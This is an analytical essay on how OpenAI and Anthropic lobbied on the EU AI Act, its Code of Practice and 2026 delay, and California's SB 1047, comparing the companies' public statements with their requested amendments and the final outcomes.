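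In 2022, OpenAI already had a way to verify images made by DALL·E. For text, it relied on prohibiting customers from misleading their users. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described labels for images, their extension to audio, and continuing work on other formats, including text. As a substitute, labelling was therefore weaker for text, which the proposed rule had covered, than for images.

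OpenAI also wanted to exempt updates made for safety reasons from a new conformity assessment, as long as it did not expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or rights. If harm appeared later, the provider would have to withdraw the update and complete an assessment before restoring it. The company gave the example of hate speech filters, which may need a quick fix because new social movements can change what counts as abuse. The concern is sensible, but the provider would have decided for itself which updates were for safety. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that it might not need conformity assessments at all because it was a general-purpose provider.

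OpenAI wanted to keep drafting tools used in education and employment out of the high-risk category. One of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and test writers could use the model to draft exam questions. OpenAI agreed that a system used as "a primary input" to hiring decisions should be high-risk, but its proposed wording covered systems "intended to make decisions", which might have left out some tools that only advise.

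OpenAI supported a quick procedure for adding new uses to the Act's high-risk list, and welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission remove uses as well. Faster additions were the only item in the paper that could have made the Act stricter.

### What the legislators did with the requests

| Request | Council text, November 2022 | Parliament text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
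| No default high-risk status for general-purpose systems | Adapted high-risk duties; misuse clause kept | Separate, lighter duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Drop the item on human-seeming content | Not in the text | Dropped | Not in the text; disclosure duty instead |
| Exempt safety updates from reassessment | No; some changes planned in advance are exempt | No; changes planned in advance are exempt | No; changes planned in advance are exempt |
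| Narrow the education and employment uses | Exempts output that is "purely accessory" to a decision | Covers only systems that pose a significant risk | Exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |
| Let the Commission add and remove listed uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, under conditions |

The governments rejected OpenAI's main request two months after receiving the paper. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), its negotiating position, kept the wording on misuse that OpenAI had wanted to remove. It softened the duties in other ways. They would apply only once the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems, and the Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act took effect to do so. Providers could also carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

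Parliament was more accommodating. It adopted its text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the decision, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The text was Parliament's opening position for talks with the governments, which lasted until December, though Perrigo called it the final text.

Parliament's text dropped the item on human-seeming content and created a category for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It required their developers to assess risks, prevent the generation of illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the new category. These duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems, but OpenAI's 2022 paper had not proposed general obligations like them.

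The changes on education and employment were mixed. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, said the new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Parliament added a check that the company hadn't offered, requiring a provider that considered its listed system harmless to notify a national authority, which had three months to object. Providers faced fines if they misclassified a system and began selling it before that deadline. Parliament also expanded the education list to include software that watches for cheating in exams and systems that "materially influence" admissions.

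### Altman's tour and the critics

OpenAI met the Commission again on 31 March 2023 and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. According to the Commission's record, an employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", OpenAI's practice of releasing models and adjusting them in response to use. The company also said it could instruct its AI to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had already found ways around such refusals. The reported part of the record contains no new request to change the Act.

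On 24 May, eight days after he proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate, Altman was in London on a tour of world capitals. He told reporters there that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later, after meeting European leaders, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*.

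TIME published the 2022 paper on 20 June. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, reviewed it and concluded, "They got what they asked for." She accused OpenAI of using the public benefits of AI to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Leufer read the paper as a request to let the company regulate itself. He said that OpenAI boasted about its precautions but refused whenever anyone suggested making them a legal minimum.

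Leufer's reading is partly right. OpenAI cited its own safety measures as a reason not to class its systems as high-risk. But its proposed wording would also have made two of those measures, misuse assessments and mitigation, legal conditions of exemption. These conditions would have been weak because each provider would have judged its own performance.

OpenAI answered that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers" and that the Act had changed a great deal since. The record of the June meeting makes the first claim plausible, since OpenAI had asked how it could help. Even if policymakers did invite the paper, the requests in it were still OpenAI's. A paper with redrafted articles also goes well beyond the factual replies that the EU's transparency rules exempt.

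### Did OpenAI's lobbying change the Act?

OpenAI's lobbying probably helped shape the Act, but the evidence does not show that the Act would have been different without it. Microsoft, Google and BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, also lobbied, arguing that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's principle of regulating by risk.

The paper's known recipients also make it harder to credit OpenAI with the outcome. The documents show that OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, but the Council refused the main request. Parliament, which dropped the item on human-seeming content, is not among the recipients shown. OpenAI may well have lobbied members of Parliament too, but documents released by the Commission would not reveal it.

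Another possible explanation for the new category is the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before ministers were due to approve the Council's position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Members of Parliament then had good reason to write rules for such models whether or not OpenAI had asked for a separate category. The strongest evidence of OpenAI's influence is that Parliament removed the item on human-seeming content, the exact provision the company had named. But the item would have made every capable chatbot high-risk, so other developers had the same reason to oppose it.

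### The final rules for general-purpose models

Parliament and the Council still had to reconcile their approaches, both of which the Council described as attempts to share responsibility more fairly among the companies that build and use AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. The negotiators kept binding duties, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

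The Act sets two tiers of duties for developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models. All developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. This threshold covers all the frontier companies but not small developers.

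A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the high-risk duties. This is close to what Microsoft and Google had wanted, but the model's developer keeps separate obligations. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them was due to start in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

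### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees the rules, asked independent experts to draft the Code, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Drafts appeared in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

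The final safety chapter lists fewer risks that every signatory must assess than the first draft did. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation of people, and large-scale discrimination. The final version drops automated research and discrimination as separate items, though developers must still look for other systemic risks through a general procedure. Campaigners for fundamental rights objected to the change. Companies complained about other provisions. In early 2025, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised the drafts' requirements on copyright and outside testing, and Meta said it would not sign the text as it stood.

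The final version still requires outside testing, unless a new model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. These exceptions make the rule less burdensome, but a developer launching a much more capable model would still need outside evaluators if they were available.

The day after the Code was published, OpenAI announced that it would sign. The company said it had taken part in the drafting and that the Code reinforced many safety measures OpenAI had pioneered. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed the whole Code, though Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign,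 arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and must show its compliance another way.

xAI's choice suggests that a developer could object more strongly to the rules on copyright and disclosure than to those on catastrophic risk. This complicates any attempt to read a signature as support for safety regulation, or a refusal as opposition to it. Meta's public objections concerned the Code as a whole, so they don't show whether it would have accepted the safety chapter by itself.

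### The 2026 omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties as part of an "omnibus", a law that changes several others at once. It argued that companies could not be expected to comply before the technical standards were ready. Digital-rights groups called the proposal a rollback of protections. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before most of those duties would have applied.

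The omnibus moved the start date for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which take effect on 2 December 2026.

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, had openly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. OpenAI's interest in a delay was indirect, because the high-risk duties now fall mainly on companies that build hiring or education products, some of them with OpenAI's models. A delay makes those models easier to sell, but it doesn't relieve OpenAI of the duties for general-purpose models, which had already begun.

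OpenAI published its 2026 statement on Europe four days after the omnibus took effect. It asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and did not mention the delay. It also endorsed a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which implements the disclosure approach OpenAI had recommended in 2022.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has also offered its cybersecurity models to European agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. PYMNTS reported that a Commission spokesperson welcomed the company's offer to give officials access to a new model. Such access can help regulators understand what a model can do, and also introduces a product to potential customers.

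### Lobbying sums and register entries

TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reported that the technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying in a year, 55 percent more than in 2021. Meta spent the most, about €10 million. The figures come from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying. LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* (2026) found 173 companies and associations, from all industries, that each declared at least €1 million a year in the EU Transparency Register. Together they declared €381.75 million.

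These totals don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic spent lobbying on the AI Act. An individual entry in the register wouldn't either, because each organisation declares one annual amount for all its EU lobbying.

OpenAI's entry in Germany's lobby register is no more specific. Its Irish subsidiary first registered on 12 April 2024, a month after the European Parliament approved the final Act, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The entry still listed the same broad aim in August 2026, after the Code and the omnibus. OpenAI placed that aim under data protection and information security, digitalisation, internet policy, and research and technology, and did not name any provision it wanted to change.

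### The five questions

When OpenAI asked for relief under the Act in September 2022, Altman had not yet proposed licensing to Congress. OpenAI's paper also endorsed "oversight and governance of AI beyond industry alone" and called the Act a key mechanism for public trust. Comparing the paper with his speeches eight months later therefore exaggerates the contradiction. It is better to compare his own statements in May 2023, when he asked Washington for licences and complained about the Act in London. Even these positions are compatible, because his licences would have applied to the most capable models, while the Act's high-risk category covered uses such as recruitment software. But he complained publicly, while the wording OpenAI had proposed remained private until TIME obtained it.

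OpenAI's requests in 2022 are known with unusual certainty because the company's own text survives. Evidence about the Code is weaker. The public can see who signed and how the drafts changed, but OpenAI's signature doesn't show which provisions it argued for or against during the drafting.

Compared with the drafts then under negotiation, nearly every request in the 2022 paper would have reduced OpenAI's obligations. Placing the duties on customers might also have entrenched large developers, since a start-up building a recruitment tool would have borne costs that its supplier avoided. But OpenAI never asked the EU to abandon the Act, and it later supported a category that gave it new duties.

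The conditions that OpenAI offered in 2022 largely described what it said it was already doing, so meeting them would have required little change. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required more. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, but three months later it agreed to the Code, which required it to assess harmful manipulation. Signing also committed it to outside evaluation in some cases and to reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The Act would have imposed related duties anyway, but frontier developers could decline the Code's version of them, as Meta did in full and xAI did in part.

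As OpenAI had wanted, the final law did not automatically classify its systems as high-risk. The law also gave drafting tools in schools and workplaces a way out of that category, but it did not include the exemption for safety updates. OpenAI's 2022 proposals included nothing like the systemic-risk tier, which puts the heaviest duties on the company as a developer.

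## California's SB 1047 in 2024: Anthropic's conditional support and OpenAI's opposition

In 2024, a year after OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked Congress for binding rules, California's legislature was close to passing some in SB 1047. Both companies wrote to state officials about the bill, and their letters soon became public, whereas OpenAI's requests to Brussels had stayed private for nine months. Anthropic asked for fifteen changes, got about half of what it wanted, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and proposed no amendments.

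### The bill before the August amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored it. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then published an analysis of the June version, which describes what the bill required before the companies sent their letters.

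The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The computation threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the committee said no such models were yet known to exist. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Critical harms also included damage on that scale from a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

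Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and be able to shut the model down. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and name tests sufficient to show this. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2028, it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves).

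A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors, review developers' annual certifications, charge fees and revise the computing threshold from 2027. The state Attorney General would enforce the rules. Injunctions, damages and orders to shut down or delete a model would require harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee mentioned no such condition for civil penalties, which could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. These maximum penalties would have exceeded $10 million and $30 million for any covered model.

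The bill also required companies that ran large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. Cluster operators and developers had to publish uniform prices. Employees could report violations to the Attorney General, and developers could not punish them for it.

The committee stressed that the bill would not create a licensing regime. The bill was milder than Altman's 2023 proposal to the US Senate for a new agency, because developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. The auditor's certificate would have come close to a licence, though a private auditor would have issued it. The committee also thought the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

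### Anthropic's argument for deterrence

Anthropic (2024) set out its position on 23 July in a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The bill had changed slightly by then, but it still contained the "reasonable assurance" standard and the Frontier Model Division (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Anthropic said it would not support that text. It promised support if legislators made all its amendments, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

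Anthropic agreed with much of the reasoning behind SB 1047. It said that models would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It wanted a law requiring all frontier developers to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about whether they followed it. Its main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred.

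Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew which precautions would prevent an AI catastrophe. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience building frontier models would know less, and that if the agency set the wrong standard, developers would spend their effort complying with it. It thought a developer that expected to be held liable for a catastrophe would have a reason to find out what works and to change course as it learned. After a catastrophe, a court could compare the developer's protocol with the best practice of the time and hold the developer partly responsible if a defect in the protocol had contributed.

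Anthropic also had to explain why a developer should be responsible for what its customers do. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train its model to refuse, and therefore has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This was a concession, because Anthropic sells access to its models and had accepted in writing a theory of liability that plaintiffs could use against it.

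The case for relying on deterrence is weaker than the case for caution about standards. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a developer has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times its value. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce it, because insurers would want to inspect developers' precautions, but Anthropic did not ask for that in July. It also described it as an advantage that developers who doubted catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", although most of the harm would fall on other people.

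Liability also applies after the harm has occurred, so Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act early when catastrophic risk was imminent. That power is useful only if the state learns of the danger in time, but Anthropic also wanted developers to file fewer documents with the state, report incidents later and face narrower whistleblower rules.

Anthropic had a stronger argument about timing. In July 2024 the industry's oldest safety protocol, Anthropic's own, was ten months old, and binding standards written then might well have become outdated. But a law can let developers write their own protocols and still require an independent check. In July 2023 Amodei had asked Congress for something stricter, compulsory tests before release. A year later his company wanted each developer to choose its own tests and the state to judge them only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent.

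### The fifteen requests and what became of them

The table lists the changes Anthropic requested in its July letter, six of which the company presented as main changes and nine as minor ones. The second column compares each change with the bill as it stood in July. The outcomes come from the enrolled bill, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and from Nathan Calvin's list of the amendments, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and so had an interest in showing that the bill had kept its force.

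| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Effect | Result in the amended bill | Objection left on 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Relieving | Partly: main penalties only after harm or imminent threat, but injunctions available earlier | Injunctions before harm; unclear audit standard |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in liability | Constraining | Yes | None; praised as a benefit |
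| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Relieving | Partly: Division gone, main powers moved to another agency | The agency's guidance and binding audit rules |
| Drop uniform pricing | Relieving | Yes | None |
| Drop checks on cloud customers | Relieving | No | Still there |
| Protect whistleblowers only on false statements and breaches of the protocol | Relieving | No | Protection too broad |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Relieving | Partly: contractors may use the developer's reporting system | Not named separately |
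| Report incidents in 15 days, not 72 hours | Relieving | No | Deadline too short |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Mixed | Yes, but the Attorney General may see the full text | None |
| Demand less exact, reproducible testing | Relieving | Partly: developers record tests before release, not before training | None |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Neither | Yes: reasonable evaluation is exempt from pre-release duties | None |
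| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Relieving | Yes | None |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all category of harm | Relieving | No, except where duties conflict with a federal contract | None |
| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10m or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Relieving | Partly: above $10m | None |
| Secure dangerous models instead of deleting them | Relieving | Yes: the bill no longer names deletion as a remedy | None |

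Twelve of the fifteen requests were for looser requirements, and only one was clearly for stricter ones. Legislators granted six requests in full, five in part and four not at all. Counting requests gives too much weight to the minor ones, though, and the larger changes need separate explanation.

The amended bill's enforcement provisions were weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect and stronger in another. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state take action against a developer that had no protocol, or lied about following one, even if nobody was in danger. The amended bill reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a developer that lied without endangering anyone could face a court order but not those penalties. But the bill also let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce any part of it before harm occurred, which Anthropic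 had wanted to rule out in most cases.

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A developer would no longer have to give assurance that a model was safe enough, only to act as a reasonable developer would. Under the enrolled bill, courts would have to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. This was close to what Anthropic had proposed. Comparing developers could raise the standard when one company improved its protocol, but could also keep it low if all the protocols were weak.

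The revised bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and moved its main functions to the state's existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency only to raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. The Board of Frontier Models, which would oversee this work, grew from five members to nine. Nidumolu's Reuters report, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, said the revision had removed a government oversight committee, which is true of the Division but not of the Board.

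Anthropic's July letter did not mention audits. The June version would have required developers to get an auditor's certificate before each release from 2028. The enrolled bill instead required an annual independent audit from January 2026 and publication of a redacted report. Audits would have started earlier, but an unfavorable one would not by itself have blocked a release. Legislators also added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. These additions are the main evidence that the August amendments did more than narrow the July text.

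The enrolled bill did not include Anthropic's proposal to narrow its whistleblower protections. It protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic wanted the bill to protect only reports of false statements or of failure to comply with the developer's safety protocol, arguing that the broader wording invited "spurious" complaints that could leak trade secrets. But under Anthropic's proposal each developer would decide what its protocol contained, so the bill would not have protected an employee who reported that the protocol itself was dangerously weak. Anthropic said it did not want to limit the protections already in California's Labor Code.

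Anthropic argued from experience that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people trying to deal with them. That is plausible for a complicated technical failure, but less persuasive for a theft of model weights, because the state could have gone two weeks without knowing that someone dangerous might have a copy.

Anthropic's requests about cloud computing would have helped other companies more than Anthropic itself. Nidumolu noted that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were backers of Anthropic, and both run large cloud businesses that would have had to check customers and publish prices. Anthropic's stated reasons were that the customer checks duplicated federal requirements and that the pricing rule had nothing to do with catastrophes. The second reason is hard to dispute, and Calvin reported that start-ups had also complained about the pricing rule.

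### Anthropic's letter to the governor

The Appropriations Committee passed the amended bill in mid-August. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reports that Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter, signed by Amodei, that described the new text as halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version.

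Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain of this. He thought the burden on companies like Anthropic was manageable and that the $100 million threshold largely exempted smaller firms. He most valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety protocols, because some developers had none, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.

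Amodei never used the word "support" to describe Anthropic's new position, and he did not ask Newsom to sign. That was consistent with the July letter, in which Anthropic had reserved its decision if it got only some of its amendments. The endorsement was lukewarm, and a governor inclined to veto the bill could have cited the faults Amodei still saw in it. These concerned injunctions, the agency's role in audits, cloud customers, incident deadlines and whistleblowers, though Amodei thought all of them manageable if the state enforced the law with restraint.

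Two other passages in the letter help in judging Anthropic's later conduct. Amodei wrote that federal regulation might be best in theory but that Congress would probably not act in time. He also wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. By that estimate, the company's main argument against pre-harm enforcement would start to weaken in August 2026.

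### OpenAI's argument for federal rules

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter that it opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, signed the letter and copied it to the governor and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI said it shared the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models.

OpenAI's main reason for opposing the bill was national security. Kwon wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks should be left to federal agencies with the expertise to manage them, and that if states competed for the few qualified people, every agency would have less expertise. He also argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation, help China and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He cited Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee,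 who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state.

The point about expertise is serious, and Amodei had conceded part of it. But the enrolled bill already dealt with some of the overlap. It required the state's guidance to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests models, and it would have yielded to any federal law that overrode it. The state law could therefore have applied until Congress acted.

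To show that federal rules were on the way, OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research computing, and the third bill would fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of the three would have required developers to test models, publish safety protocols or submit to audits. The company preferred federal regulation but had not endorsed a federal bill with duties comparable to California's.

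Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is nearly right. Kwon objected to state enforcement of the protocols and to the Board of Frontier Models, but only because a state would run them. He did not say that the protocols were too demanding or the definitions wrong, so his letter gave Wiener no amendment to make that would win OpenAI over. Kwon also thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, in which OpenAI may have made more specific requests.

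The next day two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders, who had been on the technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy, responded publicly. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told the governor and legislative leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it when "actual regulation is on the table".

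They argued that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised to the White House and, in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. It would also require the company to show the public that it was keeping its promises, and impose consequences if it broke them and caused harm or imminent danger. They rejected the warning about an exodus from California because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its head office was. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat in Europe and stayed.

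That refutes the claim that companies would move to escape the law. It does not rule out that developers might withhold models from Californians, as Lofgren also warned, though giving up such a large market would have been costly. Saunders and Kokotajlo had a grievance against OpenAI, which had threatened to cancel departing employees' vested shares, worth millions of dollars, unless they agreed never to criticise it. But their central comparison rests on OpenAI's own statements. They also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the amended bill beneficial. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

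### Google, Meta, Musk and the companies' own staff

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to Nidumolu, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable for developing and deploying AI. Trade associations, including TechNet, also opposed it. Meta had a particular interest because it releases its models' weights for anyone to download and modify, and a developer cannot shut down copies it no longer controls. The bill addressed this by applying the shutdown duty only to models and copies under the developer's control, and by exempting people who spent less than $10 million modifying a model.

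Elon Musk supported the bill, posting on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass it. He added that he had favoured AI regulation for more than twenty years. His company xAI was building models large enough that the bill would probably have covered it before long. The post shows support for a rule likely to constrain his own company, but it is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's or OpenAI's letters because Musk discussed no provisions and asked for no changes. He was also suing OpenAI, which gave him another reason to back a bill it opposed.

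In September, 113 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed a letter backing the bill, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. They included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and 37 people who worked at companies opposing the bill, 19 of them at Google DeepMind. The Anthropic employees who signed backed the bill more plainly than Amodei, whose support in August had been hedged.

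### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Other published tallies differ by a vote or more, probably because California legislators can add or change votes after the roll call.

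Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by the cost and computation of training them rather than by their risk (Newsom, 2024). He argued that small specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

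These two complaints call for conflicting changes. To address the danger from small models, the state would have to regulate more companies, including the start-ups that the threshold exempted. Limiting the rules to high-risk uses would be closer to the EU's original approach, which did not fit general-purpose models well. Under that approach, an ordinary chatbot would not count as high-risk, even if someone used it to help design a biological weapon.

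Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national-security implications of AI, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, as long as evidence and science supported them. He did not repeat Anthropic's remaining objections to injunctions, audits or whistleblower rules, and he criticised the size threshold that Anthropic had defended.

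Newsom's veto message may not give all of his reasons for rejecting the bill. It opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener found the message's criticisms contradictory and said he would have welcomed them while there was still time to change the bill, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. If the governor's office did not raise these criticisms during the legislative process, as Wiener implied, neither Anthropic nor anyone else could have negotiated amendments to resolve Newsom's objections.

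### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or help its chances?

The amendments, which Wiener himself connected to Anthropic, weakened the bill by removing the Division, the auditor's certificate and most pre-harm penalties. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, summed up most of what remained as a duty to have a policy, say what it was and follow it. One reading is that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to get concessions that an openly hostile company could not have obtained, and then withheld the full support it might have given in return.

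The amendments did little to win over the opposition. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, credited the bill's author with "great improvements", particularly the public reporting rules, but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill because they thought the science of testing models was too immature to support such a law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto a week after the changes (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). In the state Senate, votes against the bill rose from one on the earlier, stronger text to nine on the amended one.

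The other reading is that Anthropic helped the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta gave Wiener little he could use, while Anthropic published its terms and then wrote to the governor that a frontier developer could comply. Supporters could now answer the claim that the bill would ruin the industry by citing a company it would regulate, as Saunders and Kokotajlo did the next day. Some of the changes removed provisions that did little for safety and were easy for opponents to attack, such as the pricing rule and the threat of perjury charges. The amendments also added public reporting and the audit rules.

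Both readings could be true, because a weaker bill can be more likely to pass. It is harder to tell whether the Assembly would have rejected the original bill. The earlier Senate vote suggests that it might have passed, but senators voted before the national campaign against the bill reached full strength, and the Assembly never voted on the July text. Anthropic's share of the credit or blame is also uncertain, because Wiener was negotiating with open-source developers, academics and other companies at the same time, and several amendments addressed their concerns too.

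Some evidence would help decide between the two readings. Appropriations Committee members could say whether they would have blocked the July version. Drafts exchanged between Wiener's office and Anthropic would show whether the company asked for more in private than in public, or accepted less. Records of its contacts with the governor's office in September matter most. If Anthropic urged Newsom to sign, its tepid letter was a negotiating formality. If it stayed silent or stressed the bill's faults, the concessions won the bill very little support.

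After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group whose work led to SB 53, which became law in 2025. A company that sincerely wanted the law it described in July 2024 should support a bill that resembles it, so its position on SB 53 is a partial test of its sincerity.

### The five questions

The companies' public statements matched their lobbying more closely than in Brussels, because their letters became public. OpenAI presented itself as a supporter of federal regulation and opposed a state law on that ground. This was inconsistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he asked for licences. Fifteen months later, his company was endorsing federal bills that placed no such duties on it. Anthropic had also changed its position, from supporting compulsory tests before release to supporting liability afterwards, but it explained why and said when its view might change.

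Anthropic's requests are known in detail, including the number of days allowed for reporting an incident. OpenAI in effect asked California to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government, and the content of its months of discussions with Wiener's staff remains private.

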